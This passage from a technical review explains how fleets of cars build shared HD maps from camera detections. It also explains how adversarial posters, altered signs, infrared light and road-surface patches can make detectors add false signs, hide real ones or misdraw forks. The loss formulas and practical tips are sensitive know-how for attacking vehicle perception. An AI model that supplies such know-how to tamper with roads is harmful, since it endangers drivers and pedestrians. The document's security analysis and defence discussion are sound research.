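# Adversarial Manipulation of Crowd-Sourced High-Definition Maps Built from Object Detection

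## How fleets of cars build a shared map from what their cameras detect

A high-definition (HD) map is a machine-readable road map, accurate to centimetres or decimetres, that records lanes, boundaries, signs and traffic rules. Driver-assistance systems and self-driving cars use it alongside their own sensors. Mapping companies first made HD maps with small fleets of survey vehicles, and many still do. Carmakers and their suppliers now also collect map data from ordinary cars on everyday trips, whose cameras already detect signs and lane lines to help the driver. A crowd-sourced map is one that many such cars build or update through their reports.

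A crowd-sourced map depends on object detection, in which software finds objects in sensor data and gives each a class, a position and a confidence score. Detectors make mistakes, and people can cause them deliberately. If a car doesn't share its detections, a mistake usually lasts only as long as the misleading object is in view. Once uploaded, however, the mistake may enter the shared map and reach vehicles that have never passed the place. Adversarial manipulation of a crowd-sourced map means deliberately introducing errors into it this way.

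### What an HD map holds

An ordinary navigation map guides a person along the right road, and the driver watches for everything else. *High-Definition Maps* (Elghazaly, Frank and colleagues, 2023) puts its precision at 5 to 10 metres, compared with about 50 centimetres for the enhanced maps used in driver assistance and under 10 centimetres for HD maps. The HD figure is a convention. Wijaya, Jiang and colleagues (2024) report in *High Definition Map Mapping and Update* that people in the industry usually ask for 10 to 20 centimetres, and they know of no official international document that sets a requirement. An HD map also records which lanes a driver may lawfully enter from each lane at a junction, whereas a navigation map shows only that the roads meet.

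*An End-to-End System for Crowdsourced 3d Maps for Autonomous Vehicles* (Dabeer, Gowaikar and colleagues, 2017), which describes one of the earliest complete crowd-sourcing systems, gives two ways that vehicles use this detail. A car can work out where it is, ideally to within 10 centimetres, by matching the signs and lines it sees against those in the map. It can also use the map as an extra sensor with a longer range. The paper gives the example of a sharp turn 50 metres ahead that a truck hides from the camera. A false entry can do the most harm in this second use, because the car cannot yet check the map against its own view.

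Suppliers divide the contents differently (the mapping companies HERE and TomTom each use three layers), and no single standard exists. Elghazaly and colleagues sort them into six:

- **Base map.** A three-dimensional model of the surroundings, typically a cloud of measured points from lidar (laser scanning) or from camera images.
- **Geometric layer.** Shapes that software extracts from the base map: lane centrelines and borders, kerbs, crossings, the positions of signs, the height of the road surface.
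- **Semantic layer.** The meaning of those shapes, including speed limits, driving directions and whether a lane is for turning. A point in the geometric layer is only a set of coordinates until this layer labels it as a stop sign or a traffic light.
- **Road connectivity.** The links between lanes and roads, which the planner, the software that chooses a vehicle's route and path, needs in order to find lawful turns and lane changes.
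- **Priors.** Patterns from past drives, such as accident zones, the likely state of a traffic light or the chance that a parking space is free.
- **Real-time data.** Closures, roadworks, congestion and other current conditions.

A shared map needs to store very little data about a speed-limit sign. *Automatic Map Update Using Dashcam Videos* (Zhanabatyrova, Souza Leite and Xiao, 2021) describes a system that updates maps from dashcam footage. Its semantic entry for a sign consists of latitude, longitude, class name, colour and date of detection, without a picture of the sign.

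### One speed-limit sign, from camera to map

Suppose a road authority puts up a new 50 km/h sign. An approaching car's front camera can recognise the sign from up to 100 metres away, according to *Assessing the Impact of Fleet Size on Crowdsourced Mapping* (Badibanga Kalenda, Bonnifait and Mittet, 2026), a simulation study with co-authors at Renault. The detector examines each frame separately, so the car soon holds dozens of detections of the same sign.

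Tracking links detections of the same object across frames. The system of Dabeer and colleagues ran on one front-facing camera, a consumer-grade GPS receiver, motion sensors and a car-grade chip. Its software used the camera's movement between two frames to find the line in the later frame on which a fixed point from the earlier one must lie. The further a new detection fell from that line, the larger the penalty for matching it to the earlier object. The software chose the set of matches with the lowest total penalty and started a new track for any detection that fit no existing one.

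Positioning comes next. A single image gives the direction of the sign but not its distance. Two images from different places give two lines of sight, and the sign stands where they nearly cross. Dabeer and colleagues calculate this crossing for each corner of the sign, fit a flat plate through the corners, and then adjust the plate to minimise

Σₙ ‖Πₙ(S) − sₙ‖²

Here S is the estimated sign in three dimensions, Πₙ(S) is where its corners should appear in frame n, and sₙ is where the detector found them. The estimate can be no more accurate than the car's measurement of its own position. Badibanga Kalenda and colleagues assume errors of a few metres for a single vehicle, which is typical of automotive sensors but far too coarse for an HD map.

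The car then sends its result to the back end, the servers that merge vehicles' reports, decide on map changes and distribute them. In the architecture of Badibanga Kalenda and colleagues, the car uploads once the sign has left the camera's view, but only if the sign differs from its on-board map or the back end has an open request for fresh data from that part of the map, called a tile. A single reported change can open such a request, and every equipped vehicle that enters the tile afterwards sends its observations too.

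Dabeer and colleagues uploaded the reconstructed sign, the camera's positions and the image coordinates of the sign's corners over the mobile network. They uploaded no pieces of the image, although they considered adding visual features later. Their back end therefore used geometry alone to match reports of the same sign from different journeys. It then refined all the camera positions and signs together, using a standard technique called bundle adjustment.

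Dabeer and colleagues showed that cheap equipment could map road signs accurately. They compared their map with a conventional survey of 31 signs on surface roads in San Diego. After 25 journeys, the mean error at the sign corners had levelled off at 17 centimetres in absolute position and 14 centimetres in relative position. Bundle adjustment contributed only a 5 to 10 per cent improvement, which was within the margin of error, so most of the gain seems to have come from combining journeys. The test measured how accurately the system placed real signs and did not include any attempt to add a false one. A stationary, sign-shaped object at the roadside satisfies the same geometry as a genuine sign.

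In Badibanga Kalenda and colleagues' design, the back end closes its request once the merged result reaches the required quality, then sends the updated tile to all vehicles. Even cars that have never driven down the road then have the new speed limit in their maps.

Errors can enter at the start of this chain. A false positive is a detection of something that is not there, as when the detector mistakes a billboard, a pole or part of a building for a sign. A false negative is a real object that the detector misses, perhaps because a truck or a branch blocks the view. For front cameras, Badibanga Kalenda and colleagues take a false-positive rate of about 2 per cent and a false-negative rate of about 10 per cent as typical. They also assume that the camera reads the type of sign correctly 95 per cent of the time. Averaging many position measurements will not correct a misread speed limit.

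Attackers try to cause the same two failures. An appearing attack makes a detector report an object or boundary that does not exist, and a hiding attack makes it miss a real one. In the simulation, ordinary false signs appear at random places within each camera's field of view, so two cars seldom report the same false sign. But a misleading object beside the road stays in place, so every passing car encounters it and many can make the same mistake, which engineers call a common-cause error.

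### Lines, and how a neural network draws them

A map records signs, traffic lights and poles as points, each with a position and a type. It records lane dividers and road boundaries as lines, which a camera seldom sees in full. The shape of a line matters, so errors can vary in degree. A boundary may be missing, bent, or shifted half a metre to one side. The map records crossings as polygons.

Painted lines were harder for Dabeer and colleagues to map because their software located them by projecting their pixels onto the plane of the road, a calculation that is very sensitive to the angle between camera and road. That angle changes by a few degrees with the number of passengers. Correcting for it during the drive roughly halved the error in estimated lane width. The system then described each stretch of line as a smooth curve through a few control points.

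Newer systems use a neural network for most of this work. In online map construction, the network predicts nearby road boundaries, lane dividers and crossings from the vehicle's own sensors as it drives. Early versions were slow. HDMapNet labelled patches of ground and then grouped them into lines with hand-written rules, and VectorMapNet predicted the points of a line one after another. *MapTR* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to predict all the points of all the lines at once, and many later systems build on its design.

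MapTR starts from six camera images that together cover the full circle around the car. An image network converts each image into features, which are numbers that summarise the edges, textures and shapes in each part of the picture. Another module transfers these features to a single grid seen from above, with the car at its centre. The grid covers an area 30 metres wide and 60 metres long, and in MapTR-tiny, the more accurate version of the model, each cell is 30 centimetres across. At this stage the grid holds the features for each patch of ground but is not yet a map.

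A second network, the decoder, turns the grid into lines. It begins with 50 empty slots, more than the usual number of map elements in a scene, and gives each slot 20 points. Over six rounds, it exchanges information among the slots, samples the grid around the current points and refines their positions. Each slot ends up with a score for each class (crossing, lane divider or road boundary) and 20 pairs of coordinates. The points, joined in order, trace an open line or a closed outline. A slot with a low score for every class counts as empty.

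A lane divider has no natural beginning, so its 20 points describe the same line in either direction. The outline of a crossing can start at any of its 20 points and run either way, which gives 40 equivalent orders. Training that treats only one order as correct penalises the network for right answers, so Liao and colleagues compare each prediction with the equivalent order that fits it best. In their tests, this raised the overall score from 44.4 to 50.3 out of 100, and the score for crossings from 34.4 to 46.3.

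With longer training, MapTR-tiny reached a mean average precision of 58.7, compared with 40.9 for the camera version of VectorMapNet, and processed about 11 frames a second on a desktop graphics card. Mean average precision is higher when a model finds more of the real elements and reports fewer false ones. A prediction counts as a match if it lies close enough to the true line, with thresholds of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres. So a leading model of 2022 still missed or misplaced many elements on nuScenes, a public dataset of normal driving without attacks. The form of the output also suggests that an attack could remove a boundary from the map by lowering its confidence score, or misplace it by shifting its points while the score stays high enough.

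Accuracy has improved since then. According to *MapGCLR* (2026), *MapTracker* follows map elements from one moment to the next and improves the result considerably. Other systems give the network an older or simpler map to guide its predictions. HRMapNet stores the network's predictions from earlier drives in a global map and uses that map in later predictions, so a wrong line from one drive could influence the next. Research on shared maps is also making one car's predictions less separate from the fleet's stored map. *End-to-End Generation of City-Scale Vectorized Maps by Crowdsourced Vehicles* (2025) criticises the many crowd-sourcing methods that still pass data through a series of separate stages, because designers cannot optimise such a process as a whole.

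### Eight million cars

The best-documented commercial example is Road Experience Management (REM), the mapping system of Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of cameras and chips for driver assistance. Mobileye (2026) announced in July that REM had drawn data from over 8 million vehicles, which covered 34 billion miles in the previous year. Five of the world's ten largest carmakers contribute, and the company says REM covers more than 95 per cent of public roads in the United States and Europe.

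Mobileye's annual report for 2025 makes a narrower claim about coverage, which is safer to rely on. The company estimates that its data covers over 95 per cent of the motorways, trunk roads and primary roads in each region, about 0.8 million miles in each, and "a large majority" of other road types. Coverage is also a poor guide to how often cars pass. The 2025 total works out at roughly 4,300 miles per vehicle, and few of those miles may be on any given side street.

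In REM cars, a chip behind the windscreen analyses the camera images and uploads small packets of already classified features, which Mobileye calls Road Segment Data, instead of video. The packets total about 10 kilobytes per kilometre, or about 70 megabytes a year for the average car. Mobileye's *REM™ Gives Our Autonomous Vehicles the HD Maps They Need* (2021) explains that sending raw images would raise privacy problems and use far more bandwidth, while packets of this size pass easily over an old 3G connection. The back end compares each packet with the existing map and updates the map where it finds a change. Mobileye says it mapped about 25,000 kilometres of road in Japan within 24 hours, in a 400-megabyte file.

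The finished map, which Mobileye calls the Roadbook, includes more than signs and lines. Mobileye also lists drivable paths, the speeds people commonly drive, rights of way, the lanes each traffic light applies to, and temporary conditions such as construction zones and debris on the road. Some of this information comes from observing how people drive, which a survey vehicle cannot do on a single pass.

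Cost is the main reason suppliers prefer this method. In UKi Media & Events' *Automatic for the people*, a trade-magazine article of January 2024, Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, put conventional mapping at about 10 million dollars per city and added that the map must then be updated as the streets change. Shashua has a commercial interest, but researchers with no product to sell describe the same problem. *Maps for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists high production costs, manual annotation and slow updates among the main limits of HD maps, and Wijaya and colleagues conclude that survey fleets alone cannot keep up with changing roads. They also note that data from ordinary cars is much less certain.

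The savings also affect security. Mobileye's *Road Experience Management* page advertises "fully automated" map generation, whereas the conventional process involves manual work. Automation removes a person who might have noticed that a new sign looked odd. Because uploads are compact, the back end receives a car's detections without the images behind them, so any checks must rely on object classes, positions and whether other cars report the same objects.

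### Where an attacker can act

An attacker can interfere with this chain in three places: the scene the cameras record, the reports vehicles send, and the stored map.

An attacker who wants to alter the scene needs physical access to the road or its surroundings, or a position from which light can reach the road or the cameras, but no password or network connection. The cars that send the error to the back end are genuine and accurately report what their detectors found, so checking the sender's identity will not expose the deception. The attacker also needs some knowledge of how the detector responds, either from the model's internals or from trials with a similar model, and must make the effect last while a moving car views it from changing distances and angles.

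An attacker can submit false reports without visiting the road if the back end accepts the data as coming from a vehicle. The attacker might take over a real car's software, steal the credentials it uses, or create Sybil devices, which exist only in software and pose as separate vehicles or phones. If a normal report is a short list of object classes and coordinates, the attacker does not need to fake an image, but the positions and times must still be plausible for a car on that road.

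To change the stored map directly, an attacker needs permission to write to the back end or control of the channel that delivers updates. Such an attack is an ordinary computer intrusion or the work of an insider, and it bypasses both the detector and the merging of reports. A change to the master copy reaches every vehicle that downloads the tile, while a change to the copy in one car affects only that car.

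## Making a detector see a false sign or miss a real one

Someone could add a false speed limit to a shared map by putting up a copy of a real sign for cameras to detect, but every passing driver and road inspector would read it too. Security researchers have mostly studied less obvious methods: a pattern that a detector takes for a sign but people see as a poster, or a marking that hides a sign from a detector but leaves it readable to people. Attackers compute these patterns because nobody can tell by eye which colours and edges a neural network will respond to.

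### What the attacker's loss rewards

YOLO detectors, which researchers favour for their speed, turn each image into many candidate boxes. Each candidate has coordinates, a box confidence (how likely the box is to contain any object) and a probability for each class. The software keeps only the candidates that score above a threshold. An attack has to push a score above that threshold to create an object or below it to remove one.

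Engineers train a detector by adjusting its internal weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the colours of a pattern, using a loss that falls as the detector gets closer to the mistake the attacker wants. In a white-box attack, where the attacker has access to the model's internals, the attacker can calculate how a small change to each pixel would alter the loss, make the changes that lower it, and repeat. The resulting pattern, printed or displayed, is called an adversarial patch.

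Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, give a loss for each kind of attack. Their appearing attack minimises

(1 − C) + β Σⱼ (pⱼ − yⱼ)²

Here C is the box confidence where the poster appears in the image, pⱼ is the probability the detector gives to class j, and yⱼ is the probability the attacker wants. The first term favors detecting an object there, and the second favors classifying it as the attacker's chosen class, such as a stop sign, and no other. The weight β sets the balance between the two terms.

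Their hiding attack minimises

αC + βp + c/F

Now C and p are the box confidence and class probability of the real sign, and the detector misses the sign if either falls below its threshold. F measures how much the patch changes the sign's features in the network's middle layers. Because F is in the denominator, larger changes to these features lower the loss. Zhao and colleagues found that disturbing the features at this earlier stage holds up better when conditions change.

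DiffSign, a newer appearing attack, stops trying to raise the detector's score for the target sign once that score reaches the detection threshold. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) averages max(0, T − s)² over the candidate boxes that best overlap the poster, where s is the score and T is the threshold. The attack searches for a picture inside a text-to-image generator instead of adjusting pixels one by one, and a second loss term keeps the picture close to a description such as graffiti of a ghost. Removing the detection term cut success in simulation from above 80 per cent to under 1 per cent, so an odd-looking picture alone rarely fools the detector.

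A patch can hide an object without touching it, because detectors use the object's surroundings as evidence. *DetectorGuard* (2021), which proposes a defence, distinguishes patches over the object, close to it and far away, and cites earlier attacks that succeeded even with far-away patches.

Few attackers will have access to the internals of a carmaker's detector, so most would need a black-box attack, in which they can only query the model and observe its outputs. *Agent-OBJ* (2026) describes a language-model agent that repeatedly rewrites the description of a pedestrian-like 3D object to find a version that both a camera detector and a combined camera-lidar detector miss. Testing each candidate requires querying both detectors once from every viewpoint, which is easy on a computer but hard when the detector runs on a chip sealed inside a car.

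Most roadside attacks therefore depend on transfer, meaning that the attacker computes a pattern against an available detector and hopes it also works on the real one. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, optimised one patch to hide objects from two detectors at once. On a third detector, which they had not used in training, the patch reduced mean average precision to 32.1 on a standard image collection, compared with 56.9 for a plain grey patch and 37.5 for the best earlier method. The improvement over the earlier method is modest, and for printed patches the paper shows example images but gives no success rate.

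### Surviving the approach of a moving car

A pattern computed for a single image often fails when printed. As a car approaches, the pattern grows from a few pixels to a large part of the frame, its angle changes, and sunlight may wash it out. Printers reproduce some colours badly, and cameras distort them further. Tracking software will also probably discard an object detected in only one or two frames as sensor noise.

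The usual remedy is Expectation over Transformation, which trains the pattern on many simulated views at once:

minimise over δ: Σₓ Σₜ L(f(R(x, δ, t)))

Here δ is the pattern, x is a scene, and t is a combination of distance, angle and lighting. R draws the pattern into the scene under those conditions, f is the detector, and L is the attacker's loss. A pattern that depends on one exact arrangement of pixels scores badly on the sum, so the search favours features that remain effective across the whole range of conditions.

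Zhao and colleagues found that random distortions were not enough, because detectors also rely on an object's surroundings. A stop sign on a pole beside a road is harder to hide than a cut-out on a blank background. So they trained their patterns in realistic road scenes and used only muted colours, which printers reproduce more faithfully.

In their outdoor tests, distance affected the two attacks in opposite ways. Hiding worked in 89 per cent of frames at 20 to 25 metres, but in only 70 per cent at 10 to 15 metres. The appearing attack's success rate exceeded 98 per cent at 5 to 10 metres on a cloudy day and, in sunshine, fell quickly beyond 15 metres. A sign fills more pixels up close, as it does for every car that drives past, so the detector has more evidence to use. This helps a poster that imitates a sign and hinders a patch meant to hide one.

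### Posters, altered signs and projected light

A poster can make a detector report a sign where none exists, and the attacker need not touch official property. Ma and colleagues point out that billboards, clothing and the backs of vehicles could carry one. A pattern on a moving person or vehicle is much less useful for attacking a map, because a car's successive lines of sight to it don't cross at a fixed point.

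An attacker can also alter a real sign. Because the sign already has a plausible position, shape and pole, the car may report an object in exactly the right place with the wrong meaning. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) describes an early method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), that can make a model classify a stop sign as a speed limit. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports a test of this method using photographs of a real speed-limit sign with printed strips over about a fifth of its surface. Four standard image classifiers identified the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases. After training that drew on a larger vision-language model, the same classifiers were correct in 12 of 16.

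All those photographs were taken from within five metres, and the models only had to name a sign, not find it in a street scene. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) also points out that the attacker must prepare an altered sign in advance, and that it then stays in view of road users for a long time. This practical weakness is worse in a map attack, because the alteration has to remain until enough mapping cars have passed.

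Projected light can change how a sign looks or, as *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) notes in reviewing earlier attacks, make a detector report objects that do not exist. It leaves no lasting mark, and the attacker can switch it on for chosen vehicles, but people can see ordinary projections. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) avoided this by mounting a display at the sign that emits near-infrared light, which some cameras register but people cannot see. They tested the attack on two kinds of traffic sign and 12 models at distances up to 20 metres and report high success rates.

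That attack needs dim light and a camera without an infrared filter, and its inventors propose adding such a filter as one defence. They tested the attack only on classifiers. Being able to target selected vehicles matters less to someone attacking a map, who generally wants every passing car to make the same mistake. A printed poster does this all day without power, whereas a projection affects only the cars that pass while it is on and bright enough.

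### Commercial cars and their memory for signs

An attack that fools a detector on a researcher's computer may have no effect on a car. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier attacks that caused misdetection more than 70 per cent of the time but did not change driving once tracking, planning and control were included. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a 2025 paper from the NDSS security conference, examined this gap in cars already on sale.

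The researchers took four commercial vehicle models, whose brands they withhold, to the roof of a parking structure out of public view. They prepared 12 attack signs from published academic work and two ordinary signs for comparison, then drove each car past to see whether it recognised them. They tried each of 30 attack combinations three times. Two combinations succeeded every time and 28 failed every time, for an overall success rate of 6.67 per cent. The original papers had reported an average of about 50 per cent for attacks transferred to unfamiliar detection models.

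Both successes involved stop signs. The study found an attack that was completely reliable against some functions of some cars, but published attacks in general performed very poorly. Three attempts are too few to rule out occasional success in the 28 cases that failed. Because the cars' software is closed, the study could not establish why particular functions were vulnerable.

They found that a likely reason for the low overall rate is spatial memorisation, their term for a feature commonly found in commercial systems. After a car detects a sign, it remembers the sign until it has driven past, even if the detector loses it in later frames. A single correct detection can therefore defeat a hiding attack, and an appearing attack may need only one false detection to succeed.

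The NDSS study introduced two measures that account for this memory, SysHA for hiding and SysAA for appearing. In simplified form, divide the approach to a sign into n short windows, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign. Let hᵢ be the chance that a hiding attack succeeds throughout window i, and aᵢ the chance that an appearing attack does. If the windows are independent,

SysHA = h₁ × h₂ × … × hₙ

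SysAA = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) … (1 − aₙ)

A hiding attack must succeed in every window, while an appearing attack must succeed in at least one. Suppose both attacks have the same chance pᵢ of succeeding in window i. The chance that hiding succeeds overall, SysHA, is the product of all the pᵢ, which cannot exceed p₁ because every factor is at most 1. For the same reason, the chance that appearing fails in every window cannot exceed 1 − p₁, so its chance of succeeding at least once, SysAA, is at least p₁. Hence SysHA ≤ p₁ ≤ SysAA, so hiding is at least as hard as appearing. They are equally hard if there is only one window, or if the attacks always work or never do. With five windows and an even chance in each, SysAA exceeds SysHA by 1 − 2 × (½)⁵, or about 94 percentage points.

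The authors then recalculated earlier attacks from outdoor recordings of printed signs. They averaged over three speeds, from 25 to 35 miles per hour, and over memorisation times from 0.05 seconds to one second, the longest they had found in the commercial cars. For the stop-sign attacks of Zhao and colleagues, the results were:

| Attacker's knowledge | Hiding, by frame | Hiding, with memory | Appearing, by frame | Appearing, with memory |
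|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 87.1% | 45.1% | 29.1% | 87.6% |
| Transfer to other models | 38.9% | 12.4% | 31.7% | 64.2% |

Hiding a real sign has a higher success rate than creating a false one when measured per frame, but a lower rate when the car stores its earlier detections. RP2's white-box hiding attack, for example, succeeded in practically every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10 per cent of those between 5 and 10 metres. Its average across frames was 56.8 per cent, but its success rate with memory was 6.6 per cent because the car nearly always detected the sign at close range.

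Memory also reduces the benefit of making appearing attacks more sophisticated. Zhao and colleagues nested one pattern inside another so that a poster would work at both short and long range. When the NDSS study applied this design to RP2, success by frame rose from 67.6 to 82.8 per cent, but success with memory rose only from 98.2 to 100 per cent. The memory figures are calculated approximations of how closed commercial software behaves, but they agree with the road tests in one respect: the three published hiding attacks averaged only 12.6 per cent success on unfamiliar models once the calculation included memory.

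### Twenty frames of one sign

To illustrate the effect of memory, suppose a camera captures 20 useful frames during one pass, the result in each frame is independent of the others, and a single detection is enough to register a sign. An appearing attack with a 10 per cent chance of working in each frame then succeeds in 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent, of passes. A hiding attack has to work in all 20 frames, so one with a 95 per cent chance of working in each frame succeeds in 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent, of passes.

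Real frames are correlated. Neighbouring frames share nearly the same angle, light and distance, so if the detector errs in one it will often err in the next. Suppose the 20 frames fall into four independent blocks of five, with identical results within each block. The appearing attack's success rate then drops to 34 per cent, while the hiding attack's rises to 81 per cent. If all 20 frames always gave the same result, the rates would be 10 and 95 per cent. Correlation makes a weak appearing attack less reliable and a strong hiding attack more reliable, but it can't reverse the inequality in the NDSS study, because an attack that works in every window has also worked in at least one.

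Mapping software may also require more than one detection, if only to calculate the sign's position. If the sign must be detected in at least two of the 20 independent frames, the appearing attack succeeds in 61 per cent of passes and the hiding attack in 74 per cent. Requiring more detections keeps out more false signs but makes real ones easier to hide. If both attacks have the same success rate per frame, hiding a real sign is still at least as hard as adding a false one, provided the software requires detections in no more than half the frames.

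The NDSS paper measured what cars recognised, not what they uploaded, and a mapping system may use a different rule from the dashboard for accepting a sign. One successful pass also produces only one car's report, which the back end may compare with reports from other cars.

### A disguised sign on two production cars

After the NDSS study appeared, Ma and colleagues tested DiffSign on production cars from two brands, with much better results for the attacker. They drove each car past its poster ten times in each arrangement on a sunny afternoon, moving the car away between runs to clear its memory. The false sign was a 5 km/h speed limit for one car and a children-crossing sign for another. The cars displayed the false sign in 97 per cent of runs overall.

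This is consistent with the low rate in the NDSS study, because DiffSign is a newer attack designed to transfer between models, it only makes signs appear, and memory helps it. The sample was also narrow, with two vehicles and two types of sign. In tests with the researchers' own camera and detector, the false speed limit sign succeeded in at least 96 per cent of frames in sun, under cloud and at night. The false stop sign succeeded in 85.4 per cent of frames in sunshine and 47.8 per cent at night.

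In a separate driving simulation, a car stopped for DiffSign's false stop sign in all ten runs but never stopped for the older posters. The researchers attribute the difference to range, because the detector recognised an older poster only when the car was too close to respond. A car can upload a map report after passing a sign, so a poster recognised too late to make the car brake could still produce a report.

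DiffSign works because people and detectors rely on different features. When Ma and colleagues left the word out of their stop-sign pictures, only 19 per cent of people still recognised a stop sign, but the detector still did in 82 per cent of cases. Leaving out the sign's shape reduced the detector's rate to 62 per cent. In another survey of 121 people, 21 per cent took the finished pattern for a real sign and 41 per cent thought it likely to appear in daily life. The disguise is far from perfect, but a driver who notices a strange poster has little reason to connect it with a map.

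Defences inside the detector gave mixed results. Compressing or blurring the camera image stopped some attacks. Three programs that look for suspicious patches left DiffSign with success rates of 83, 58 and 44 per cent. NutNet, the program with the 44 per cent rate, also cut the detection of genuine signs to 4 per cent, so a mapping fleet could hardly use it. ContraNet, which checks whether an image's meaning agrees with the detector's output, caught patterns without text but missed patterns that contained some. Ma and colleagues suggest training detectors to rely more on the words and numbers on signs, so that an attacker would have to include text that people would also recognise.

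### Ghost vehicles on the road

Attackers can also make a detector report obstacles that don't exist. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, presented by Wang, He and colleagues at an AI conference in 2026, describes AdvRoad, a method for producing flat posters that resemble the road surface but make camera-based 3D detectors report a vehicle there. The researchers photographed roads from a drone, collected more than 2,000 patches of surface, and trained one network to generate posters and another to distinguish them from real road. They trained the generator to make posters that both passed as road and triggered the vehicle detector. A further search then adapted each poster to a particular scene.

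On recorded driving scenes, six detectors reported a false vehicle within two metres of the poster's centre in 37 to 63 per cent of attempts, and within half a metre in 8 to 29 per cent. Much of the success came from adapting the posters to the scene. On one detector, posters straight from the generator worked in 23 per cent of attempts, and adapted posters worked in 63 per cent.

Wang and colleagues also laid a printed poster on real ground. It worked in 49.4 per cent of cases in sunlight, 28.3 per cent in shade and 19.5 per cent indoors. They had trained the detector for their own camera, so these results are weak evidence about commercial cars. An earlier method, AdvPoster, worked 91 per cent of the time on one detector in the recorded scenes, but its single, conspicuous pattern was easy for detectors to learn. After detectors were briefly retrained on examples, AdvPoster worked less than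 2 per cent of the time, while AdvRoad's varied posters still worked about 20 per cent of the time.

A flat poster has no height for a lidar to measure, so a car with both a camera and a lidar has some evidence that the object is false. *Cross-Modal Phantom* describes how an attacker could overcome this by deceiving both sensors in a coordinated way. Many of the cars that supply map data, including those in Mobileye's system, rely on a camera.

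A ghost vehicle ahead could make a car brake hard, but it will seldom enter a lasting map. The map's permanent layers store lanes, signs and road boundaries, and leave out vehicles and pedestrians because they move. A false sign, however, belongs to a class that the map stores, and mapping software treats signs as fixed for years. Attackers can also disturb a car's predictions of road boundaries.

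Temporary map layers are an exception, because a false detection of roadworks or debris could reach other drivers quickly. But these entries have to expire soon after the reports stop, or the map would fill with roadworks that have ended. An attacker would therefore have to keep deceiving new cars to keep a false obstacle in the map, whereas a false speed limit could stay there after someone has taken down the poster that caused it.

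## Lights and patches beside the road that change the predicted road shape

A detector can recognise a sign from the sign alone, but the neural network in online map construction usually has to infer parts of the road edge, because bends, traffic and distance hide them from the camera. It infers them from whatever else is in view, including the opposite edge, which works well on most roads since the two edges run parallel. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* that this inference often fails at forks and merges, and that someone can cause the failure deliberately with a bright light or a printed patch at the roadside.

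### A fork drawn as a straight road

Lou and colleagues call a scene symmetric if its left and right boundaries have similar or mirrored shapes, as on a straight road or at a regular crossroads. In an asymmetric scene, such as a fork, merge or car park entrance, one boundary turns away while the other stays fairly straight.

They took 100 scenes of each kind from the nuScenes validation set, the part of the dataset reserved for testing. They ran MapTR and the older VectorMapNet on these scenes without interference, then classified each predicted map by the same rules they had used for the real road.

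| Model | Real road | Drawn as symmetric | Drawn as asymmetric | Boundary missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapTR | Symmetric | 80 | 19 | 1 |
| MapTR | Asymmetric | 31 | 69 | 0 |
| VectorMapNet | Symmetric | 89 | 7 | 4 |
| VectorMapNet | Asymmetric | 60 | 32 | 8 |

The paper's table lists 31 asymmetric scenes that MapTR misread, but its text gives 35. The table is probably right, because its row adds up to 100.

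VectorMapNet is clearly biased towards symmetry. It drew asymmetric roads as symmetric 60 times and made the opposite error only 7 times. The evidence for MapTR is weaker, since the gap between its 31 errors towards symmetry and 19 the other way is of borderline statistical significance. Asymmetric scenes are also far rarer in real driving than in this balanced sample, making up 19 per cent of the validation frames that Lou and colleagues examined. At that rate, MapTR would draw an asymmetric road in about 29 per cent of frames, more often than such roads occur.

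In a separate experiment by Lou and colleagues, roadside lights simulated in nuScenes images could easily make MapTR map a fork as a straight road, but could hardly cause the reverse error. When the researchers aimed to cause any error at all, the average precision for road boundaries fell by similar amounts in both kinds of scene, from 60.4 to 52.0 in symmetric scenes and from 48.9 to 38.6 in asymmetric ones. When they aimed to turn each scene into the opposite kind, precision fell to 40.8 in asymmetric scenes but only to 59.2 in symmetric ones.

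This happens because MapTR's decoder exchanges information among map elements before it determines their shapes. If something hides the start of a turn, the images contain little evidence of the turn, and the rest of the scene has more influence on the predicted shape. Because the opposite boundary and the part of this boundary before the turn are both straight, the network predicts that the boundary continues straight ahead.

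Lou and colleagues measured MapTR's uncertainty by running the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and checking how much the output varied. The uncertainty was lower when MapTR wrongly drew a symmetric road (0.178) than when it drew an asymmetric one (0.464). A filter that discarded uncertain predictions would therefore tend to keep the false straight roads and remove real forks.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

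The attacker chooses a configuration θ, which is the position of a light, or the position and pattern of an adversarial patch. Let I be the car's six camera images, T(I, θ) the same images with the interference added, and M the map model. The attacker looks for

θ* = arg min over θ of L(M(T(I, θ)), V)

where V is the false boundary that the attacker wants and L measures how far the predicted boundary is from it. The attacks on sign detectors aimed at the score of a box, whereas this one aims at the shape of a whole line.

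Testing every roadside position at every junction in a city would take far too many queries, so Lou and colleagues first narrow the search to asymmetric scenes. They find these by comparing the curvature of the two boundaries, which at any point is

k = |x′y″ − y′x″| / (x′² + y′²)^(3/2)

Here x and y are the coordinates along the line, and the primes mark their first and second derivatives. The value is zero on a straight line and grows as the bend tightens. A program averages this value over short stretches and flags a scene if the left and right boundaries differ strongly while one of them is nearly straight. It also records where the difference begins, a point the researchers call the asymmetry anchor.

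Irregular kerbs can cause errors in this rule, so GPT-4o, a vision-language model, checks each flagged scene against the map and the camera images. The two steps selected 407 of 2,095 usable validation frames, and the researchers randomly chose 100 of those for their attack tests. Carmakers could use the same procedure to find junctions where their map models need testing.

The next step ranks possible positions at each junction, favoring those where the interference would appear stronger to the cameras and cover more of their view of the anchor. Only the best candidates go on to a full simulation, with at most 400 queries to the map model per scene.

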